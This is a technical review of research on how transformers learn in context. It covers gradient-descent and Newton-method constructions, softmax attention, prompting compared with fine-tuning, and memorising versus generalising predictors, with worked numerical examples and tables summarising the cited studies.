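Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in one direction than in another. If $\lambda$ is the sum of squared inputs in some direction, one step multiplies the error there by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 5 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a learning rate of 0.2 removes all the error in the first direction in one step but leaves 90 per cent of it in the second. The extra operation turns each $\lambda$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, so with $\gamma = 0.1$ the two values become 1.25 and 0.45. This reduces their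 ratio from 10 to less than 3, so the next layer can use a learning rate that works well for both.

GD++ has more adjustable parameters than plain gradient descent, two per layer or ten for a five-layer model, which makes a good fit easier. The fit held on most unfamiliar inputs but worsened far from the training range. For deep models with different weights in each layer, the researchers usually could not find a simple rescaling that made the trained weights match the constructed ones. The evidence from weights is therefore strongest for single layers and for models that apply the same layer repeatedly.

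Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, compared full transformers, with softmax and MLP layers, to several algorithms. They proved that a transformer can take a gradient step with a fixed number of layers, and that it can perform ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. They then looked for prompts on which the algorithms give different predictions. With plenty of noise-free examples, many methods give the same answer, so a match reveals little about which one the transformer uses. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the examples don't determine a single answer, and the algorithms give different ones.

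The following prompts each contain a single two-dimensional example, and the query is (1, 0):

| Algorithm | Prediction after input (1, 2), output 5 | Prediction after input (2, 4), output 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the output of the nearest example | 5 | 10 |
| One gradient step, $\eta = 0.1$ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ridge regression, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Least squares, shortest solution | 1 | 1 |

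A gradient step and ridge regression give the same answer on the prompt with the shorter input but very different answers on the other prompt, so a comparison has to average over many prompts. Akyürek and colleagues measured the squared difference between predictions and the distance between the weight vectors that the predictions imply.

With 8-dimensional inputs, a 16-layer model was closest to least squares, and it matched the minimum-norm solution when there were too few examples to determine a unique one. When the outputs were noisy, the model's predictions matched ridge regression instead. The best-fitting penalty was always the noise variance divided by the variance of the weights, which is the optimal penalty for this task. The closest algorithm also changed with depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close, models with two to four layers were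 closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

Many procedures can arrive at the least-squares solution, however. To look for intermediate steps, Akyürek and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to read quantities from the model's internal vectors. The sum $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which both gradient descent and ridge regression need, became readable around layer 7, and the least-squares weights around layer 12. One would expect this order from either algorithm. The probes did worse on models trained with one fixed weight vector, a task that doesn't require learning from the prompt. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it, and the model encoded both quantities in a more complicated way than in the constructions.

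Another way to separate the candidates is to measure how quickly predictions improve from layer to layer. Fu and colleagues (2023) argue, in *Transformers learn higher-order optimization methods for in-context learning*, that this convergence looks more like Newton's method than like gradient descent. Newton's method also uses the curvature of the loss, and for squared loss it needs the inverse of a matrix formed from the inputs in the prompt. One version improves an estimate $M$ of this inverse step by step:

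$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM, \qquad S = \sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$$

In the example with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S$ is 5. If $M$ starts at 0.1, the Newton steps give predictions of 3.0, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98, while gradient descent gives 3.0, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. Each Newton step squares the fraction of the error that remains, while each gradient step halves it. The first two predictions are identical, so distinguishing the methods requires deeper networks.

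GD++ falls between the two. Von Oswald and colleagues note that its transformation resembles a crude approximation of the matrix inverse. Unlike the preconditioner of Ahn and colleagues, which is the same for every prompt, this transformation depends on the inputs in the current prompt. The claim that transformers learn by gradient descent is therefore accurate for one linear layer, but for deeper networks "gradient descent" refers at best to a family of methods.

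### Softmax attention and classification

Nearly all language models use softmax attention, and they predict the next token rather than a number. Softmax makes regression harder because its shares must add up to one. In the worked example, scores of 3 and 6 become shares of 0.05 and 0.95, and the head returns 0.05×2 + 0.95×4 = 3.9. A weighted average of 2 and 4 cannot reach the correct answer, 6, unless a later matrix scales it up.

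von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match a gradient step. Two heads did much better, though still not quite as well as gradient descent. When scores are small, the softmax is roughly a constant plus the score, and one head can subtract the other's constant. The trained weights of the two heads showed this cancellation.

Classification suits softmax attention better. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, placed random points on a sphere and labelled each by the nearest of several hidden class vectors, which changed from prompt to prompt. They proved that one softmax layer can take a step of kernel gradient descent. A kernel $k$ measures the similarity of two inputs and replaces the dot product in the earlier formula:

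$$\eta\sum_i y_i\,k(x_i, x_{\text{query}})$$

Here $y_i$ is a vector with a 1 for the example's class and 0 elsewhere. With a common bell-shaped kernel and inputs of length one, $k$ is proportional to the exponential of the dot product, as in the numerator of the softmax. The denominator sums every example's similarity to the query. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this as a learning rate that adapts to the prompt and shrinks when many examples lie near the query. Trained layers behaved like the construction. Softmax attention outperformed linear attention on harder versions of the task, and both the kernel and the adaptive learning rate contributed.

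The same formula describes a vote in which each example counts in proportion to its similarity to the query. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and it doesn't involve gradients. For one layer that starts from zero, gradient descent and this vote are the same computation, so no experiment on such a layer can decide between the two descriptions. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence but argue that the smoothing view is limited to single layers. With more layers, later steps work on the errors left by earlier ones, which happens in gradient descent but not in a simple vote.

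Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, extend the theory to several softmax layers. They consider two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a weight vector $\theta$ that should separate them. (They use "logistic regression" loosely, since their loss is exponential.) Let $z_i = y_i x_i$, so that $\theta \cdot z_i$ is positive when $\theta$ classifies example $i$ correctly. If the loss is the sum of $e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}$ over all examples, dividing its gradient by the loss itself gives the step

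$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\sum_i \frac{e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\theta\cdot z_j}}\; z_i$$

The fraction is a softmax, so here it is part of the algorithm rather than an obstacle to it. The layer attends most to the examples that $\theta$ currently classifies worst and moves $\theta$ towards classifying them correctly. Zhang and Cao prove that each layer can take exactly one such step. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, more layers bring $\theta$ closer to the direction that leaves the widest margin between them.

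They also prove that training can find these weights. They train one layer to imitate a single step of ordinary gradient descent and then apply it repeatedly, rather than training the whole network on the task. The layer learns normalised gradient descent instead, presumably because that is the version softmax attention can express.

### What the proofs assume

The assumptions of these results differ in ways that matter for language models:

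| Source | Task | What each token holds | Attention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Oswald and colleagues | Regression | Input and output together | Linear, any depth | Construction |
| Ahn and colleagues | Noise-free linear regression, normally distributed inputs | Input and output together | Linear, any depth | Minimum for one layer, critical points for more |
| Zhang and colleagues | Noise-free linear regression, normally distributed inputs | Input and output together | Linear, one layer | Training reaches the minimum |
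| Dragutinović and colleagues | Classification, inputs of length one | Input and label together | Softmax, one layer | Construction |
| Zhang and Cao | Two classes, linear boundary | Input times label, plus a separate slot for the weights | Softmax, any depth | Construction, and training of one layer |

Garg et al. and Akyürek et al. used more realistic transformers, with softmax attention, MLP layers, and separate tokens for inputs and outputs. But the evidence about these models comes from their predictions and from probes, while the close match between trained and constructed weights comes from much simpler networks. None of these models were trained on text, so the results don't establish whether pretrained language models use such algorithms.

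In text, an example's input and output also occupy different positions, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model with inputs and outputs as separate tokens. Training took about ten times as long, and the model matched one gradient step rather than two, apparently because the first layer had to combine each input with its output. This worked only with softmax attention in the first layer. Just before the model's performance improved, that layer became sensitive to the next token, which suggests that each input position was copying the output that followed it. A language model reads from left to right, so the output position would instead have to copy the input before it. A previous-token head could do that if the input were a single token.

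In a model that reads from left to right, examples cannot attend to later ones, which also changes what stacked layers compute. In the construction, every example attends to all the others. If the example (1, 2) could not attend to (2, 4), the first layer would reduce the output of (1, 2) only from 2 to 1.8, instead of to 1. The second layer would then predict 4.74 for the query instead of 4.5. That is closer to the true answer of 6 in this case, but it no longer matches the prediction after the second step of gradient descent.

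## Whether pretrained language models run gradient descent

Language models pretrained on text may handle the examples in a prompt differently from transformers trained on regression. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) separates two versions of the claim that these models also run gradient descent. In the first, which matches the constructions for linear regression, the transformer fits a small implicit model, such as a linear function, whose weights are not among the transformer's own. In the second, stronger version, a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the transformer itself on the examples. Evidence against one version may not count against the other.

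### Attention as a weight update

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, defend the stronger version. They start from an older result about a single linear layer with weights $W_0$. Gradient descent changes these weights by

$$\Delta W = \sum_i e_i\, x_i^{\top}$$

where $x_i$ is a training input and $e_i$ is its error signal, the gradient at the layer's output times the negative learning rate. (Vectors are columns in this section.) For a new input $x$, the update contributes $\Delta W x = \sum_i e_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$. This is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values.

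Dai and colleagues apply the same step in reverse. If a head without softmax reads keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$ from the examples in the prompt, its output for a query $q$ includes

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q) = \Bigl(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Bigr) q = \Delta W\, q$$

Attention to the rest of the prompt gives a similar term, $W_0\,q$, so the head computes $(W_0+\Delta W)\,q$. In the earlier example with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $\Delta W$ is 1.0, the weight that the first gradient step gives.

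This regrouping works for any keys and values, but it amounts to gradient descent only if the values are error signals for some loss. In the regression example they are, because the outputs 2 and 4 are the errors of a model whose weight is zero. For a pretrained model, Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" by analogy, but the algebra doesn't show that they reduce any loss. With softmax attention, adding examples to a prompt also leaves less attention for the rest of it, so the first term changes too. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may be more complex than their linear version.

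### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

Their main evidence is therefore empirical. They used two GPT models pretrained on text, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six classification datasets, mostly about sentiment. They tested each model with up to 32 examples in its prompt, and also without those examples in the prompt after fine-tuning it on them. To keep the two conditions similar, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and took one training step per example, in the order of the prompt.

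| Average over six datasets | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without examples | 55.4% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy with examples in the prompt | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 |

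The fourth row covers test items that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. With examples in its prompt, the model also got most of these right, but it was accurate on the test items in general. On the sentiment dataset SST2, for instance, the smaller model with a prompt got 91.8 per cent of these items right and 92.7 per cent of all items. The measure also ignores items that the model got right only with prompting, and the accuracies suggest that there were many. Part of the gap in accuracy between prompting and fine-tuning arises because the researchers chose the prompt examples that worked best.

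The last two rows compare the models' internal workings. Both values would be about zero for random changes, so the effects of prompting and fine-tuning have something in common. But a cosine of 0.186 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, which is closer to unrelated (90 degrees) than to identical (0 degrees).

Dai and colleagues also designed a form of attention with momentum, a technique that speeds up gradient descent by averaging recent gradients. Their version adds a decaying sum of recent values to each head's output. In models with 350 million parameters, it raised average few-shot accuracy from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. They regard the improvement as support for the gradient descent view. But momentum also gives recent tokens more weight, which they note was already known to help language models.

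### Similarity scores and untrained models

Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues measured the similarity of attention outputs. The original measure rescales each output vector to length one before subtracting the output without examples. Let $z$ be the output without examples, and let prompting and fine-tuning add two unrelated random vectors, $r$ and $r'$, each with a squared length of $3\|z\|^2$. If all three vectors are at right angles, both new outputs are twice as long as $z$. After rescaling, the two changes are

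$$\frac{z+r}{2\|z\|}-\frac{z}{\|z\|}=\frac{r-z}{2\|z\|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{r'-z}{2\|z\|}$$

Both contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 1/4, higher than either average in the table, even though $r$ and $r'$ have nothing in common. The artefact depends on the size of the changes, so it may not explain the whole score. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, omitting the rescaling reduced the average from 0.187 to 0.102.

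They then ran the test on a model with random weights, which can't learn from a prompt. The corrected score for attention outputs, averaged over five datasets, was 0.09 for both the trained and the untrained model, so this similarity doesn't depend on anything the model learned in training. The result for attention patterns is less clear. The trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15, and the trained model scored higher on three of the five datasets.

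A prompt's effect on each layer depends only on the layers below it, whereas a layer's gradient in fine-tuning also depends on the layers above it. To remove this difference, Deutch and colleagues tried a variant of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns only from that prediction's error. The corrected similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention patterns. They call the results mixed because the scores are still low and the variant's larger updates may account for some of the increase.

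### The order of the examples

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the regression studies show only that some transformer weights run gradient descent. They test the hypothesis that any pretrained transformer does so on any well-defined task, though they grant that this hypothesis may be too strong.

Their main argument is that two procedures that always give the same output must be equally sensitive to the order of their examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages the loss over all examples, so order makes no difference, but language models often change their answers when the examples in a prompt are reordered.

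Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning did. Shen and colleagues tested variants of gradient descent that do this on LLaMA-7B, with ten orderings of eight examples from a news classification dataset. The model's output probabilities still varied much more with the order of the examples in the prompt than with their order in fine-tuning.

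Stacked attention layers that carry out gradient steps can also give predictions that depend on the order of the examples if the model reads from left to right. If the second pair in the worked example is changed to (2, 5), no line through the origin fits both pairs. When each example attends only to itself and earlier ones, the prediction for 3 after two layers is 5.70 if (1, 2) comes first and 5.64 if (2, 5) does. Order effects therefore rule out exact gradient descent on the whole set of examples, but not an approximation that works from left to right.

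Shen and colleagues also compared the whole output distributions of prompted and fine-tuned models on four datasets, using one to eight examples. They fine-tuned either the full model or the value matrix of a single layer. For each pair of conditions, they counted how many of the ten most probable tokens were the same. The overlap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller than the overlap between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also used examples much less efficiently. On the news dataset, it reached 42 per cent accuracy with 8 examples and 69 per cent with 512. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model identifies the task and uses what it has already learned about it.

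These results count against the specific forms of fine-tuning tested. The main comparison used 200 epochs of training on at most eight examples, which risks overfitting, whereas Dai and colleagues made a single pass. It was also infeasible to search every subset of weights for an implicit model.

Their argument from sparsity is weaker. The regression construction of von Oswald and colleagues, scaled to LLaMA's dimensions, needs query and key matrices in which more than 99.99 per cent of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer entries near zero. But rotating the coordinates of the residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it, would replace the zeros with nonzero values without changing what the head computes, so a model could implement the construction without having sparse matrices.

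### An identity that holds for any context

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe prompts as weight updates without dropping the softmax. They look at the MLP layer that follows attention. Let $W$ be its first weight matrix and $a$ the attention output that it receives without some part of the context. Adding that part changes the input to $a + \Delta a$. The following change to the weights would have had the same effect on the original input:

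$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\Delta a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}$$

The check takes one line, because $a^{\top}a = \|a\|^2$:

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa + W\Delta a\,\frac{a^{\top}a}{\|a\|^2} = W(a+\Delta a)$$

For example, let $W = (1, 1)$, $a = (3, 4)^{\top}$ and $\Delta a = (1, -2)^{\top}$. Then $W\Delta a = -1$, so $\Delta W = (-0.12, -0.16)$. The altered weights applied to the old input give 0.88×3 + 0.84×4 = 6, and the old weights applied to the new input give 4 + 2 = 6.

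Many matrices would pass this check. Dherin and colleagues prove that theirs has the smallest sum of squared entries, and that it doesn't change the layer's response to any input at right angles to $a$. It has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. In a standard transformer, the residual stream also carries $\Delta a$ past the MLP layer, so the full result adds $\Delta a$ to a bias term. With both changes in every layer, the equivalence holds for the whole network.

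The derivation doesn't depend on why the input changed. The identity holds for worked examples, for random words, and for a model with untrained weights. It also holds when the context makes the model recall a stored sentence or, in Chollet's terms, acts as a key that selects a stored program. In each case the context shifts $a$, and that shift has a matching $\Delta W$, so the identity alone doesn't show whether the model is learning or retrieving.

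Describing the weight updates as gradient descent adds little by itself. Dherin and colleagues track how $W$ changes as each token is added to the context, and write each change as a gradient step on a loss. But the loss is different at every step, and they define it from the change it is meant to explain. They point out that any sequence of additive updates can be written this way. Each loss is also linear in the weights, so unless the change is zero, it has no minimum for the updates to approach.

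Dherin and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They call the update implicit because the model never computes it, and they contrast their approach with research that traces a model's actual circuits. They claim that a context has the same effect as a small, exactly specified edit to the weights, and that the pattern of these edits can be informative. For instance, with linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the edits add up to exactly one step of gradient descent on squared error, which matches the construction for linear regression.

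Their experiments use transformers trained on linear regression. As the number of examples grew, the implicit edits reduced the error much as fine-tuning the MLP weights on the same examples did, and the two sets of updates pointed in similar directions. This similarity in those models doesn't follow from the identity alone. The researchers also replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time. The identity still held, but the edits no longer converged as the context grew. The identity therefore can't explain any difference in how well the two designs learn from a prompt.

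$\Delta W$ depends on $a$, so each query token needs its own edit, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all later queries. Dherin and colleagues tried to find a single edit that would replace the context for all queries. They fitted it to between 1 and 100 queries in a one-layer regression model and tested it on 100 others. As the number of fitted queries grew, the edited model came close to the original model with its context. Unlike the identity, the claim that one edit works for many queries needs empirical testing. Even if one edit worked, that would not rule out retrieval, because a stored program selected by the prompt would also apply to every query.

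### Hidden Markov sequences

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), Dai, Gao and colleagues looked for algorithms inside models pretrained on text. They are a different group from the one that wrote the 2022 paper. Their prompts were sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random among hidden states, usually four in this work. Each state emits symbols with its own probabilities. To predict the next symbol well, a language model has to estimate these probabilities from the sequence and often also infer the current state.

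The researchers varied how predictable the moves and the symbols were and used 2, 4 or 8 symbols, which gave 75 sources. They drew 4,096 sequences from each and tested 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. They compared the models' predictions with those of an ideal predictor that knows the source's true probabilities, and with four kinds of algorithm that have to learn from the sequence:

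| Algorithm | How it predicts the next symbol |
|---|---|
| Linear n-gram | Each of the last $n$ symbols adds a learned amount to the score of each possible next symbol |
| Non-linear n-gram | Each combination of the last $n$ symbols has its own learned prediction |
| Spectral | Counts of single symbols, pairs and triples determine how to update an estimate of the hidden state |
| Baum–Welch | Repeated passes over the sequence estimate the source's probabilities |

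The language models usually approached the ideal predictor as the sequences grew longer. No algorithm matched them on every source and at every length. The researchers excluded Baum–Welch because it performed strongly on short sequences, while the models improved gradually. They kept the other three algorithms as candidates.

They then proved that a transformer can carry out gradient descent on an n-gram predictor. The number of layers need only grow with the logarithm of $n$, and the transformer can take a similar number of gradient steps. They also showed, by combining existing results, that a transformer can run the spectral algorithm. Both results establish only that suitable weights exist, so neither helps determine which algorithm a pretrained model uses.

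The evidence about whether a pretrained model actually uses these algorithms comes from Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. At each layer, Dai, Gao and colleagues reduced the residual stream to its main directions of variation and trained a probe on these to recover the quantities each algorithm would compute. To test whether the model used those quantities, they ran it on one sequence, inserted the corresponding information from another, and checked whether its prediction changed accordingly.

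The probing and intervention tests often gave different results. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, the probe could read the prediction of a bigram model, which uses only the latest symbol, but inserting a different bigram prediction had almost no effect. The same intervention worked well when the latest symbol nearly determined the hidden state. The linear n-gram prediction, based on four symbols, had a strong effect in both cases. In the noisy case, the model's output came to match the linear n-gram predictor by the 64th symbol, but it still did not match the bigram or spectral predictors after 4,096. In OLMo-2-1B, which did poorly on the task, the probe could read the hidden state accurately, but interventions failed completely.

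Dai, Gao and colleagues conclude that language models seem to learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations". Their evidence supports "finite-window" better than "gradient-descent-like". They compared the model's activations with n-gram weights from ridge regression, which they solved with a formula rather than by gradient descent. A good match shows that the model makes similar predictions from a window of recent symbols, but not how it computes them. The quantity they inserted was also the n-gram predictor's finished score for each possible next symbol, which is already close to the model's output.

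Copying heads are another possible explanation. For the non-linear n-gram predictor, ridge regression amounts to counting what followed the current combination of symbols before, with some smoothing. An n-gram head does nearly the same thing, without gradient steps. The linear version isn't a table of counts, because it adds up separate contributions from each position. With four symbols and a window of four, it has 64 weights, while a full table has 1,024 entries. But the researchers group the two versions together for much of their analysis of the model's activations.

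### Evidence that would identify an algorithm

A test can identify which algorithm a model runs only if the candidate algorithms would produce different outcomes. One such test is to alter an intermediate result and check whether the later layers respond as a given algorithm requires.

In the regression example, the correct weight for the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) is 2, and the first layer reaches an estimate of 1.0. Researchers could change the model's internal state at that point to correspond to an estimate of 3.0, which would raise the prediction for the query from 3.0 to 9.0. If the model runs gradient descent, the next layer should halve the error and predict 7.5. If it runs Newton's method, the next layer should overcorrect and predict 4.5. If the model had already finished its calculation and was only passing the answer on, the prediction would stay at 9.0.

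To run such a test on a pretrained model, researchers would first have to find the intermediate estimate, then show that the same rule predicts the effect of changing that estimate in different layers, tasks and prompts. The interventions on Qwen replaced one finished prediction with another, so they could not test whether the model had reached its prediction by successive corrections.

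## Choosing among stored tasks or inferring a new one

When a model predicts better after seeing examples, it may be working out a new rule or recognising which rule from its training data fits the examples. Researchers who generate the training data know every training task, so they can calculate what an ideal learner of each kind would predict and check which one the model resembles.

### Inference over stored concepts

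In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) describe in-context learning as recognition. They suppose that each training document has a hidden concept that shapes all of its text. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to infer the concept from what it has read so far. If a prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and ends with "Marie Curie was", the model can infer the same concept and answer "Polish".

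For a set of concepts $\theta$, the prediction is

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_\theta p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

Each example shifts the second factor towards the concepts that predicted that example well. If the true concept and a rival start out equally likely, and the rival makes every example half as probable as the true one does, the odds against the rival are about a thousand to one after ten examples.

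Prompts jump between unrelated examples in a way that training documents don't. A biography of Einstein, for instance, wouldn't go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, the model still infers the right concept if the evidence within each example outweighs the misleading evidence from the jumps. Longer examples make this easier. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept is one of the training concepts.

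To test this second assumption, they trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model with its own transition probabilities. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. But a four-layer transformer did not learn from prompts that came from five new concepts. It also failed to learn if its training documents contained only one concept, or if they contained every possible transition in random order.

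The theory doesn't cover two of Xie and colleagues' results. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same loss on the training distribution, but the larger one was more accurate on prompts (85 per cent against 81). LSTMs, which are recurrent networks without attention heads, reached 96 per cent, so recognising a stored concept doesn't require induction heads or any other attention mechanism. Xie and colleagues also suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by combining familiar meanings with general operations such as copying and reordering, but they did not test this.

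Researchers disagree about whether pretrained language models perform Bayesian inference. If the order of examples carries no information, a Bayesian learner's predictions must have the martingale property, which means that they stay the same on average when the learner samples further examples from its own predictions. For instance, if a learner gives "heads" a probability of 60 per cent and samples a toss at those odds, its updated probability must still average 60 per cent. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models as a source of expert knowledge, cites evidence from the same year that language models violate this property. Such a violation rules out exact Bayesian inference, but the models could still roughly approximate it.

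### The memorising and generalising predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) returned to linear regression to make the contrast exact in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Before training, they drew a fixed pool of $M$ weight vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ from a normal distribution with variance 1. Each training prompt used one vector $w$ from this pool and contained examples $(x_j, y_j)$, where $y_j$ is $w\cdot x_j$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

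The memorising predictor is the best predictor for someone who assumes that the prompt shows one of the training tasks. It estimates the weights as an average of the stored vectors:

$$\hat w_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\, w^{(m)}, \qquad p_m = \frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \bigl(y_j - w^{(m)}\cdot x_j\bigr)^2\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \bigl(y_j - w^{(l)}\cdot x_j\bigr)^2\right)}$$

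The shares $p_m$ are a softmax over the training tasks, and the tasks that best fit the examples receive the largest shares. This is literally retrieval, because the prompt only sets the weights on the stored tasks.

The generalising predictor is the best predictor for someone who assumes that the prompt may show any task from the wider family, in this case any weight vector from the normal distribution. It is ridge regression on the prompt:

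$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

The rows of $X$ are the example inputs, and $y$ lists their outputs. No individual training task appears in this formula.

Suppose there are only two training tasks, with slopes +1 and −1, and the noise and the prior both have variance 1. The prompt contains the examples (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), so the true slope is 0.5. The squared errors add up to 1.25 for slope +1 and 11.25 for slope −1. The softmax turns these into shares of 0.993 and 0.007, so the memorising predictor estimates a slope of 0.993 − 0.007 = 0.99. The sum of $x^2$ is 5 and the sum of $xy$ is 2.5, so ridge regression estimates a slope of 2.5/(5 + 1) = 0.42. At $x = 1$, each method's prediction equals its estimated slope.

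| Examples in the prompt | True slope | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| (1, 0.5) and (2, 1), ten times each | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

The memorising predictor is better on a training task, where ridge regression still shrinks its estimate too far toward zero after two examples. On the new task, further examples bring ridge regression closer to the true slope, but they only increase the weight the memorising predictor puts on the nearest stored slope.

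### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on prompts with up to 16 examples and eight-dimensional inputs. They varied the number of training tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the models matched the memorising predictor, so they did well on training tasks and poorly on new ones. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' experiment, which used only five concepts.

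With more tasks, the models moved towards ridge regression. The memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a vector close to the true one. But the models approached it much faster and clearly outperformed the memorising predictor on new tasks.

To locate a threshold, the researchers increased the number of training prompts without adding tasks. With up to about $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, the extra training favoured memorising, as one would expect from more practice on the same tasks. With $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks or more, it brought the models closer to ridge regression. The models had ample opportunity to learn the individual tasks, since a standard run of 128 million prompts showed each of the 32,768 tasks about 3,900 times.

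This result is surprising because the training loss measures performance only on the training tasks, for which the memorising predictor is optimal by definition. Above the threshold, a model can solve new tasks only because it hasn't fully minimised that loss.

To test whether imprecise storage of the tasks could explain this result, Raventós and colleagues blurred the memorising predictor by replacing each stored vector with a bell-shaped cloud, using the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformers still did better. The researchers also trained a smaller model for four times as long, in case training had ended too soon, but its threshold stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. With few tasks, this model first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards memorising. The turn came later with more tasks, with the time roughly doubling for every fourfold increase in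 their number. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks, the model did not turn back within the run, even where this trend implied that it would. The researchers acknowledge that the runs were finite and that the learning rate fell over time, so a later return to memorising remains possible.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of input dimensions doubled, from $2^{14}$ at 8 dimensions to $2^{16}$ at 32. The number of vectors needed to cover all directions grows much faster, exponentially with dimension, so the models were not just filling the space with stored tasks. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Increasing the capacity of the smaller model raised the threshold.

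A "new" task here has new weights, but it is still a linear function with inputs and noise like those in training. The experiment doesn't show that a model trained on linear functions can infer a different kind of function. It is also unclear, as Raventós and colleagues point out, how to count the tasks in a body of text, so nobody can yet say whether a language model is above or below such a threshold.

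### In-context learning that fades

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a model can learn from its prompt at one stage of training and later stop doing so. Their models read eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a ninth image. Three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from the prompt. But each character had the same label throughout training, so the model could also store the labels in its weights.

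The researchers measured copying with prompts in which two characters were randomly labelled 0 and 1, so stored labels could not help. Accuracy rose well above chance, then declined while the training loss kept falling. Meanwhile, the models slowly got better at labelling characters that had no match in the prompt. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 training steps, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

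Copying could solve every training prompt, so the models did not have to abandon it to fit the training data. Deeper models showed the same decline. The decline was gentler when the training data contained more characters, presumably because the model encountered each one less often. A moderately skewed mixture of common and rare characters delayed both the rise and the decline of copying, but an extreme skew prevented it from emerging. The decline also appeared with token vectors from LLaMA models in place of images. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, seemed to eliminate the decline, in line with Raventós and colleagues' finding that weight decay favours generalising.

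The memorising predictor still counts as in-context learning because it needs the examples to identify the task, whereas the stored solution in these experiments can ignore them.

### Two circuits for Markov chains

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced how a network carries out each strategy. They drew $K$ random Markov chains with ten states each and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from these chains. A network could learn to identify which stored chain produced a sequence, or to estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence itself. Identification requires less evidence, because picking one of 64 equally likely chains takes six bits, whereas a new chain has ten sets of ten probabilities to estimate.

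Both strategies can use either the overall frequency of each state or the frequency of each transition, which gives four phases. The order in which a network passes through them depends on $K$:

| Number of training chains | Phases in order |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Generalising from frequencies, memorising from frequencies, memorising from transitions |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | Generalising from frequencies, generalising from transitions, memorising from transitions |
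| Above about 7,000 | Generalising from frequencies, generalising from transitions |

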